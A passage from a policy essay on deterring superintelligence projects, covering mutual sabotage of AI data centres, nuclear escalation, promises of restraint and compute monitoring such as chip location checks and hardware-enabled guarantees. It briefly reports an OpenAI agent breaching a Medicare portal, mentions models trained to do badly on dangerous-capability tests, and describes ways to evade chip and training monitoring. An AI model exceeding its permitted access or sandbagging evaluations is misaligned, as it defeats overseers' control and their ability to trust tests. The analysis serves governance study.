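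In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe the main trigger as "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A rule against this would be a safety norm, since it would limit how developers may build AI and reduce the risk of losing control. But a rival would also fear a superintelligence that its owner controlled perfectly, so careful development would not remove the threat unless the developer also gave up its bid for dominance.

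For MAIM to work, a rival must be able to see the project and disrupt it in time. The state under attack must also avoid escalating to a wider war.

### Can a rival see what it would need to see?

Large data centres are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and Khoja think security at most AI companies is lax enough for well-resourced states to spy on them. A state would therefore probably know that a big project existed, but it would find it much harder to learn what the project had achieved.

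Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch. A developer can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, and could also hide or disperse its work. David Abecassis makes a similar case in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge a new model's abilities from a distance, when even its developers can't reliably predict them and those abilities may grow after training as people find better ways to use the model.

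Jason Ross Arnold raised the same concern in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Poor visibility could lead a state to attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In the earlier model, poor visibility raises *f*, the chance of a false accusation, and lowers *p*, the chance of detection.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test that threshold. Governments could clarify their limits in talks and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

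The comparison with cyberattacks is limited because intelligence recursion may be harder to detect. A blackout across a country is obvious, even if nobody has said in advance how large a blackout must be to bring retaliation, but intelligence recursion could begin inside a data centre that looks the same from outside as it did the month before. The proposal for inspections is also circular, as MIRI pointed out. A state would need to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat.

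### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and too hot to build underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A developer could protect itself better, but this would take time and money away from its research.

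The Gulf strikes partly support this, because they show that large commercial sites can stay out of service for months. In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline. The Bahraini outage may have had more than one cause, since TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed another attack there in July.

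If its site were attacked, a developer with other sites could continue elsewhere, and if someone had tampered with the training, it could return to a saved copy of the model. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the strategy exercises that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

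A small extension of the earlier model shows why delay may not be enough. Suppose a project would be worth *G* to its government and cost *I* to attempt. A rival detects it in time with probability *p* and then acts with probability *q*, and the sabotage destroys a share *x* of the project's value. The government does better by not starting only if:

*pqx* ≥ 1 − *I*/*G*

With invented values of 100 for *G* and 10 for *I*, the right side is 0.9. If *p*, *q* and *x* are each 0.8, the left side is 0.51, so the government goes ahead. All three would have to be about 0.97 to deter it. Sabotage must be closer to certain as the prize grows relative to the investment.

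The rival could make up the difference by threatening other things the government values. If carrying out the threat also imposed a loss *L* outside the project, the condition would become:

*pq*(*xG* + *L*) ≥ *G* − *I*

In the example, *L* would have to be at least 61. MIRI warns about this shift from deterrence by denial, which makes the project likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes the country suffer for attempting it. Punishment on that scale would be much more likely to start a war.

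Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat too weak to stop a project could still steer the developer towards a less dangerous method. Suppose recursion would be worth 100 and a slower, supervised approach 80, at the same cost. If the rival sabotages only recursion, with the same probabilities as before, recursion is worth 49 on average and the supervised approach is still worth 80, so the developer does better with the supervised approach.

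This use of sabotage seems more persuasive to me, but it works only if the developer believes that the rival will leave the slower project alone, even though that project might eventually make the developer just as dominant.

Secret sabotage makes it harder for a developer to believe that complying will end the attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can identify the saboteur, but an unidentified saboteur can't tell the developer which conduct would make the attacks stop.

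### Is there enough time?

Barnett and Scher (2025), also at MIRI, describe a similar arrangement, "Threat of Sabotage", in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They are uncertain whether it would arise or last. It would be stable only if states could detect and respond to a forbidden project within its "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If detection takes three months and a response takes two, even a powerful response would come too late for a breakout time of four months.

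Abecassis argues that recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if those projections proved wrong. Both estimates are uncertain because nobody has observed the process from start to finish.

Barnett and Scher suggest that states could also use monitoring to detect a breakout sooner, or lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. But if AI systems that could automate research already existed, a country might break out quickly with little compute. States might then have to delete those systems, and it would be difficult to confirm that no copies remained.

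MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of compute needed for frontier training. A rival could then detect a breach sooner and would have longer to respond. But the rule would also forbid many harmless projects, and a government would find it harder to justify attacking a data centre that had not yet trained anything.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in the Threat of Sabotage scenario as high and the risk of losing control of AI as moderate. Even if the great powers stopped fearing that a rival would dominate them, they might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. Barnett and Scher therefore prefer an internationally coordinated halt and see mutual sabotage as, at best, a step toward one.

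### Escalation between nuclear powers

A state that sabotages a nuclear power's most valuable project has to consider how the victim might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The expected retaliation *r* could exceed almost any *V* in the earlier condition for carrying out a threat, *V* ≥ *k* + *r*. The ambiguous American threat that Hendrycks and Khoja cite as a successful deterrent would also deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

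In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. The nuclear balance lasted because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

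Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They say agreed steps of escalation and regular communication would make the danger more manageable. They also expect governments to come to see a bid for superintelligence as an aggressive act.

A state would probably consider sabotage if it believed a rival was about to dominate it, but that doesn't make the threat a dependable way to enforce a rule. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many uneven steps, in which case there may never be a moment when a government is frightened enough to attack. If he is wrong, governments may recognize that moment only when it is too late to act.

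### What happened after Israel bombed Iraq's reactor

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. An older case has a clearer outcome. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb.

Iraq never put the reactor into operation. Instead, it began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, and its staff grew from hundreds to thousands. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the reactor had been poorly suited to making weapons, and that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Defenders of the strike reply that it closed off the plutonium route and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. These views are compatible, since the strike may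 have gained time while making Iraq more determined.

International inspectors learned the full extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. After its defeat, Iraq had to give them powers and access that the earlier bombing of one building had not secured, and they used these to dismantle the programme.

Osirak was also an unusually easy target, because it was a single imported facility and Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A project spread across several American or Chinese data centres would be much harder to stop. Delay might achieve more with AI, because a developer that loses a year of new compute can fall far behind, but it would achieve less if another reckless developer took the lead.

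### How concentration helps a state with little compute

A frontier developer may depend on a few very large sites, which are easier to find and threaten than many small ones. Epoch AI's figures imply that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has over a million H100-equivalents, or about two-thirds of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A state that could never build or buy that much capacity might still be able to disable it.

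Such a state also has little AI infrastructure to lose if the target retaliates in kind. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war, an attack meant to stop a future threat, if it could neither disrupt nor steal its rivals' best models. The threat of attack is one of the few forms of leverage that grows as compute becomes more concentrated elsewhere. But the target can retaliate against other things, so the advantage is smaller than a comparison of data centres suggests.

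Owners can respond by spreading out their compute. If an attacker can disable three sites, a project with only three loses all its capacity, while one with ten equal sites keeps 70%. If work can move freely between sites, a training run that would have taken six months then takes about eight and a half. Dispersal therefore means the same attack delays the project instead of stopping it, though training across distant sites may be slower and more expensive even without an attack.

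In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the American AI industry resilient enough to discourage an attack. Mazarr similarly favours concealing, dispersing and defending important sites. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid drastic hardening, because it would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable.

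Barnett and Scher describe a compromise in which security would be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage the project. It is hard to see how a company could reliably keep out one group and not the other. Concealing projects would also make peaceful enforcement harder, because monitoring compute requires knowing where the chips are. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese projects, but China could follow his advice and hide its own.

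### Who could threaten whom

China and Russia are the states that could most plausibly threaten American projects. Both can attack targets in the United States, and both have nuclear weapons that might limit the American response. A threat of covert sabotage is more believable than a threat of open attack because the attacker can deny responsibility and the victim can choose not to escalate. China could also threaten the Taiwanese factories that make American chips, but attacking them would probably start a much wider war and damage China's economy.

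The United States could make the same covert threat against Chinese projects. It could threaten open force more credibly against a developer in a hostile state without nuclear weapons, though such states have little frontier AI to attack. It would not need force against an ally, because it could withhold chips.

Iran has shown that a regional power can reach data centres in neighbouring countries. Other states with suitable missiles or drones could threaten sites near them, including those that American companies build abroad. Such threats would put pressure on the sites' hosts and owners, but the developers' main data centres in the United States would remain out of reach. Australia and most European countries depend on the United States for their security, so they have no realistic military option against American developers and do not want one.

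### Reassurance from the leading state

If fear of domination could lead to an attack, the leading state has a reason to reduce that fear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI would necessarily give any state the power to do so, but an adversary might attack because it believed AI would, even if it was mistaken.

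Patell and Guest describe two ways the United States could make a promise of restraint more believable. It could make breaking the promise unattractive, for example by committing itself in public and putting its reputation at risk. Or it could make domination difficult or impossible for itself, which they call a "foreclosure guarantee". It could do this, for example, by changing how officials may use powerful AI, or by giving the models themselves rules about respecting other countries' sovereignty.

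Both kinds of promise face serious problems. A penalty that seems large today might look trivial to a country that AI had made overwhelmingly powerful, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had that power. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if they benefited from the breach. A sincere government could also lose an election or change its mind. The US government has repeatedly reversed its position on chip controls, which gives other governments a recent reason to worry about such changes.

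Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests by making a costly war less likely, though some American officials might see it as a concession. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to favor stability over the ability to win. Mazarr proposes a more limited promise, in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects.

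A US promise of restraint can help even if an adversary doesn't fully believe it. Suppose the adversary sees a 50% chance that AI could enable domination, a 60% chance that the United States would gain that ability if it is possible, and a 30% chance that it would then use it. The overall chance is 9%. If restraint measures halved the last figure, the overall chance would fall to 4.5%, which might be low enough to make war look like the greater danger. Patell and Guest add that an adversary expecting to catch up would need to trust the promise only until then.

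## What compute monitoring would change

Sanctions and promises of restraint both depend on evidence about what developers are doing. Compute monitoring, meaning any method of learning where AI chips are, who uses them or what they run, could supply some of that evidence. As of late 2026, most compute monitoring serves American export controls, so it mainly tracks where chips go. Safety norms usually concern how developers train or run models, which is much harder to observe.

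Even a perfect register of the world's chips would not have revealed OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal, because the agent probably ran in a data centre whose location, owner and tenant were well known. OpenAI found the evidence almost eight weeks later, in its own records of what its agents had done.

| Method | What it can show | Intrusiveness | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
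| Sales and customs records | Who bought chips and where the seller sent them | Low | In use |
| Inspections | How many chips are at a site, and of what type | High | Nvidia checks some customers' sites, but no international scheme exists |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is running | Fairly low | In use on a small share of Nvidia's chips |
| Customer checks | Which company rents the compute, and who owns that company | Moderate | The United States requires them for some foreign data centres |
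| Workload records and re-running | How much computing a project used, and for what | High | Cloud providers keep billing records, but verification between states is only a proposal |
| Power and network meters | Whether activity resembles a large training run | Moderate | Proposed |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Whether a chip followed a particular rule | Low, if the design works | Proposed, though some components exist |

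### Where the chips are

The cheapest method is a register of sales, in which the chip maker records each serial number and buyer, and customs officers record each shipment. The register reveals little beyond commercial information, but it usually doesn't track chips after the first delivery. Bloomberg found Nvidia's Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the manufacturer Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a Malaysian customer, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Even an accurate record of that sale could have listed the wrong country for the servers.

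Inspectors can check whether the chips are still at their registered locations. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describes how inspectors would count the chips, look for signs of tampering and set up cameras. States could start doing this almost immediately with existing technology, but they would need a detailed agreement giving them physical access to each other's data centres.

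Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a tenth of the chips registered at a site are missing, an inspector who picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 96% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. Visits have to come at short notice so that the owner doesn't have time to bring the missing chips back or hide chips that shouldn't be there.

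A location check can show remotely that a chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds can have come from at most 100*t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. Using several servers narrows down the area.

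Network congestion can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, which could lead to false accusations. To make a chip in Shanghai seem nearer, a smuggler could extract its secret key and put it in a small device in Malaysia, which would answer the messages while the chip worked in Shanghai. According to MIRI, current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. A smuggler could also simply keep the chip offline. Regulators would then have to decide how to treat chips that don't reply, since some of them could be broken or in storage.

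Even an honest reply gives only an approximate location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to reliably distinguish two neighbouring data centres. The method also can't show who is using the chip.

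### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, was initially optional. Customers install a program that sends data about their chips to a cloud service. TechInformed reports that Nvidia estimates the chips' location partly from how long they take to communicate with its servers, and Wccftech says the software shows the country in which a chip is operating.

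The software can also perform attestation, a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. Nvidia offers this for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not for the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. As a result, many chips already in use abroad lack this check.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. When BIS, the American export-control agency, audits customers, they will be able to use it to prove where their chips are. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. That is less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026 alone. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or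 what happens to a company that refuses.

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three permitted methods: site inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. Some would stop smuggling far better than others, since a company that resells its chips illegally could also sign a false statement.

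The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose the method. The department would have to impose the main requirement within a year, but only "to the maximum extent practicable", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman claims no legal expertise, but her main objection is sound. The text describes inspections as "periodic", which would allow a predictable schedule that gives smugglers time to prepare.

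The industry has disputed whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia didn't confirm this, but it has weakened the industry's case by making its own software compulsory for some customers. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that CSET found that location signals were the cheapest option.

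The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved its inclusion in the final bill on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, so the Act will probably become law, but it hadn't as of early December.

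The Act would help enforce export controls, but it would not show whether the owner of a properly exported chip was using it safely.

### Malaysia's disclosure rules

American officials can learn more about chips in Malaysia if the Malaysian government also collects information. On 12 November Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and how many AI chips they import. He also said some tenants had rented space, imported chips and then re-exported them. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of 117 approved data-centre projects have begun operating.

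The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) says Malaysia's government expects to bring a bill for the planned rules to parliament in 2027, and that the duty to declare will cover only chips under American export controls. Huawei chips would therefore go unreported, which shows how closely the plan follows American concerns. According to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), Malaysia has had separate rules on exporting and transporting powerful American chips since July 2025.

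Electricity figures could expose a data centre that imported thousands of chips but used hardly any power. They can't reveal the exact number of chips, because cooling, other equipment and idle time all affect consumption. Serial numbers and inspections would help much more, but the minister has not said whether the law will include either.

### Who uses the chips

A banned customer can use a chip from another continent even if the chip is where its owner says it is. The remote-access rule of November 2026 therefore requires exporters to get ownership records for a data centre's customers. The Vanguard USA (2026) notes that chip factories must do similar checks. Customers have to reveal their owners and business relationships, but not their data or code.

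Johari's ministry did not yet have details of data centres' Chinese customers in late November. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post, found this understandable because operators had not previously had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some data centres provide only space, power and cooling for other companies' machines, and may not know who ultimately uses them. A determined customer could also hide behind a company with no visible link to it.

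The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a way to use customer checks directly for safety. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider would confirm the notification before granting access to the compute. A government could turn this into a licensing system by denying compute to developers that failed safety tests. The scientists judged the scheme technically feasible but did not assess the politics. The scheme would miss developers that own their data centres unless they also had to report to someone outside the company.

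### What the chips do

To detect unsafe training, a monitor needs evidence about the work itself. MIRI describes three methods:

- The data centre keeps a log of what its chips did, and auditors examine it later.
- The auditors repeat part of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, and check that the results match.
- Instruments outside the chips measure electricity use and network traffic, which follow recognisable patterns during large training runs.

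Auditors can catch cheating by re-running only part of a developer's work. Suppose a developer disguises a forbidden training run as permitted work by falsifying 300 segments of its log. If auditors re-run 1% of the segments, chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment. But they can only sample what is in the log, so they also need to know how many chips the developer has and confirm that the log accounts for all of the chips' time. Inspections and location checks would therefore matter for safety, even though they don't measure it.

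The main problem is secrecy, because auditors need the developer's code, data and perhaps its model weights to repeat the work. Power and network meters reveal fewer secrets, but a developer could disguise a training run by adding useless computation or changing the pattern of communication between chips. MIRI warns that indirect methods are hard to make reliable against deliberate deception, and that this will get harder as methods for training across several sites improve.

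Confidential computing could protect some secrets. Chips with this feature can take private data from both sides, run code on it that both have reviewed, and release only the result. This way, a developer could let a foreign government test its model without handing over the weights. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that existing versions are probably not secure against every state. Even a secure test would miss whatever its questions don't cover, and a developer might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

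### How detection and resolve fit together

The earlier compliance condition, (*p* − *f*) × *q* × *L* ≥ *B*, can show what better monitoring might achieve. With *B* at 10 and *L* at 40, the target complied only if it put *q*, the chance that an accusation leads to a sanction, at about 0.56 or more. Suppose monitoring raises detection from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers false accusations from 0.05 to 0.01. The condition becomes:

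*q* ≥ 10 / (0.89 × 40) ≈ 0.28

Monitoring lowers the resolve a sender needs, so one that seemed too hesitant to deter anyone before may now be convincing enough. But monitoring doesn't make the sender more resolved. If the target puts *q* at only 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.89 × 0.1 × 40, or about 3.6, and the target still breaks the rule.

A target that complies also benefits, because its expected loss from false accusations falls from 1.6 to about 0.3 when *q* is 0.8. It then has less reason to spend money on ending its dependence on the sender.

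Better evidence does not change *g*, the chance that the sender cuts the target off regardless of what the target does. If *g* is 0.8, the left side is 0.2 × 40 = 8 even with perfect detection, no false accusations and a certain sanction, which is still less than *B*. Chinese developers that want the best American chips face a *g* of at least 0.8.

These figures also assume that the monitoring detects the relevant breach. A location check might raise the chance of detecting a smuggled server from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing the chance of detecting a skipped safety test.

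### Allies and smaller sanctions

Shared evidence can also raise *q*. A government that learns of a breach from a spy may be unable to show anyone its proof, but it can circulate an inspection report or a signed record from a chip. In the earlier example of a sanction that needed three suppliers, the target broke the rule because each supplier had only a 0.8 probability of joining. If shared evidence raised that to 0.9, the left side would rise from 9.2 to 13.1 even without better detection, and the target would comply.

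Records that identify a particular site or customer also let a sender punish only that site or customer, without cutting off a whole country. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the export-control scandal. Companies there that had done nothing wrong presumably lost their deliveries too. With reliable records of each customer's chips, Nvidia might have stopped only the suspicious orders.

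The sender loses less by imposing a narrower sanction, so its threat is easier to believe. In the earlier example where the target put *q* at 0.5, the sender lost 4 by enforcing. If it lost only 1 with a narrower sanction, it would accept retaliation of up to 11 instead of 8, and *q* would be about 0.69. With the better monitoring, a loss of about 16 would then be enough to deter the target.

### Chips that enforce a rule themselves

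With the methods described so far, someone still has to decide whether to punish a violation. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose chips that could block forbidden work automatically. They argue that this could help where ordinary deterrence fails because an actor doesn't care about punishment or is powerful enough to resist it.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would check everything going in and out. The processor could sign a statement that a model had used less than a certain amount of training compute, without revealing the exact amount or how the developer trained it. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase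 its secret keys and could destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

With such chips, *q* no longer matters, because nobody needs the resolve to impose a sanction after a breach. If *e* is the chance that the chip blocks a forbidden run, the developer's expected gain from trying is (1 − *e*) × *B*. With *e* at 0.95 and *B* at 10, that gain is only 0.5, so the developer won't try if the attempt costs more. But governments would still need the resolve to agree on the rule beforehand and to refuse to sell chips without the device.

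A chip can also enforce a rule only if someone has written it as a computation. A limit on training compute is fairly easy to define, but nobody yet knows how to test reliably whether a model is dangerous.

The design allows a form of remote shut-off. For example, the guarantee processor could require new software every three months and block the chip if the owner did not install it. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the chip by refusing to sign the next one. A simpler version would require a chip to have an unexpired operating licence for large computations. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would make every advanced chip check its licence before running, according to Infobae.

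Requiring chips to have a regularly renewed licence to keep running would remove one of the main weaknesses of chip controls, which is that chips already delivered keep working. If licences lasted a week, a government could interrupt a training run already under way by refusing to renew them. The target would lose more, and much sooner, than if it were only denied new chips. It would also have to trust whoever issued the licences every week.

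Petrie and colleagues leave open who would hold that power. The holder could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. An owner could use the keys to prove its good conduct, but it could also change the rules. If the US government alone held the keys, the chips would give it an extremely strong means of coercion, and buyers would worry about losing access in a trade dispute.

A group of states could share the keys, but much would depend on the voting rule. Suppose five states hold keys and a chip needs three signatures to keep running. At least three states would have to refuse to sign to shut it off. If the chip needed all five signatures, any one state could shut it off. But if adding new restrictions required unanimity, any one state could block them to protect a reckless developer at home. The group would probably need different rules for emergencies, ordinary updates and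 the right to keep running harmless work.

A target might refuse such chips for good reasons. A flaw in the guarantee processor could give a foreign state access to the target's secrets, and a hostile update could disable its hospitals as well as its AI laboratories. China's main cybersecurity regulator has already summoned Nvidia for questioning about verification functions, according to Tom's Hardware, although the existing software is far less powerful than a guarantee processor. Nvidia says its chips have no "kill switch". Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open and every interested government to be able to check the supply chain. This could ease some of these fears, though an open design doesn't prove that a particular factory followed it.

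Customers could also buy chips from someone else. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, and foreign manufacturers began selling satellites without American parts. A former congressman who voted for the change cites this in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) to argue against the Chip Security Act. Good alternatives to Nvidia's chips are scarcer than alternative satellites were, which weakens his analogy. It would become stronger as Huawei improved, and it is stronger for chips that a foreign government can switch off than for chips that only report their location.

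Nobody makes chips with the complete system. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that the most optimistic experts thought hardware verification between states could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was impossible. Simpler devices, such as tamper-detecting power meters added to existing machines, might be ready sooner, but they can't show what a chip is calculating.

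### Chips and training runs that escape monitoring

Chips sold before a monitoring rule takes effect may never comply with it. If the Chip Security Act passes in December 2026 and the Commerce Department takes the full year to apply it, chips exported until December 2027 may have no tracking mechanism. Those older chips will still work, but if the stock of chips abroad keeps growing 2.5-fold each year, they will make up 40% of it by December 2028 and 16% by December 2029.

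American rules also do not reach the chips that Huawei makes for Chinese customers. These are a small share of world compute, but a developer that wanted to avoid monitoring would have a strong reason to use them. China would have to monitor these chips itself or let others do so.

Developers could also divide a large training run among sites too small to attract attention. It takes 758 H100s to reach the American remote-access limit. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and at 40% of that speed, 758 of them would take just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Ten such clusters would take about 39 days if the distance between them didn't slow the work. BIS counts linked data centres together, but it would first have to discover that they were linked.

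Monitoring will miss more models as training requires less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. A regulator with a fixed threshold would eventually stop hearing about models as capable as today's most dangerous ones. If it kept lowering the threshold, it would have to monitor far more companies, including many with harmless projects. Compute monitoring could give the world advance notice of new abilities at the frontier, but it couldn't indefinitely prevent those abilities from spreading.

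None of these methods would do much about a model that someone had already published or stolen, because many of the chips that could run it are too common to track.

### When monitoring helps an attacker

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give a more general reason for doubt in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). For an arms agreement to work, each side must reveal enough to show that it is complying, but the same information may help the other side attack or gain a military advantage. If a state cannot reassure its rival without revealing more than is safe, the two will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer to stop arming. Coe and Vaynman found that this trade-off undermined arms control between the world wars, during the Cold War and in Iraq after the Gulf War.

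Iraq's fears had some basis. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq also had other reasons for hiding things from the inspectors, but other states can cite the episode when they refuse inspections.

The problem is serious for AI because governments are openly discussing sabotage. A list of data centres, with the number of chips in each, would help inspectors check compliance with a treaty, but it would also help a general choose targets. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so disclosing their locations would tell an attacker little. The layout of a site's power supply, its cybersecurity weaknesses and which building holds the most advanced model would be much more useful to an attacker.

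Hiding and dispersing data centres to protect them would worsen the conflict over how much to disclose. A state that expected sabotage would want to reveal very little, while its rival would want more evidence because the sites were hidden.

Technology might reduce this conflict by letting states prove compliance while revealing little else. A signed statement that no run exceeded a limit would be less useful to an attacker than an on-site inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also suggests neutral data centres, built and guarded jointly, where states could run sensitive tests without giving each other their models. But states would first have to trust the hardware, and inspecting the factories that make it could also expose sensitive information.

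### Who would run the monitoring

The United States could expand its current system fairly quickly, because it can demand information in return for export licences. This would work best in countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, where developers still depend on American chips. But the Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, so the United States would not have to track the chips it keeps, even though it has most of the world's compute. Washington would also choose which evidence other governments receive, and it has commercial and military reasons to accuse some developers and protect others.

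Mutual monitoring between the United States and China would cover both leading powers and could include Huawei's chips. The closest model is the New START treaty, which allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear forces 18 times a year. It worked for about a decade, but inspections stopped during the pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty shows that two rivals can give each other substantial access, but also that either can end it when relations worsen. Third countries would learn nothing from mutual monitoring unless the two governments agreed to share the results.

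An international body could give smaller countries evidence they couldn't collect themselves. Its findings would probably persuade more governments than an American accusation, especially if its staff came from many countries and published their methods. It could also report that a suspected developer had complied, which rivals have little incentive to do.

But trustworthy findings don't always restrain a strong state. On 7 March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The agency had been right, and its evidence probably helped other governments decide not to take part.

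An international body would also need permission to enter American data centres. The US government has the least to gain from that access, since it already has authority over the companies that run them, and it opposes "globalist regulation" of AI. China might offer access to its own sites in exchange. That would give the US government information it now has to estimate from satellite images, and perhaps a reason to reconsider.

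## Agreements that pool the power to enforce

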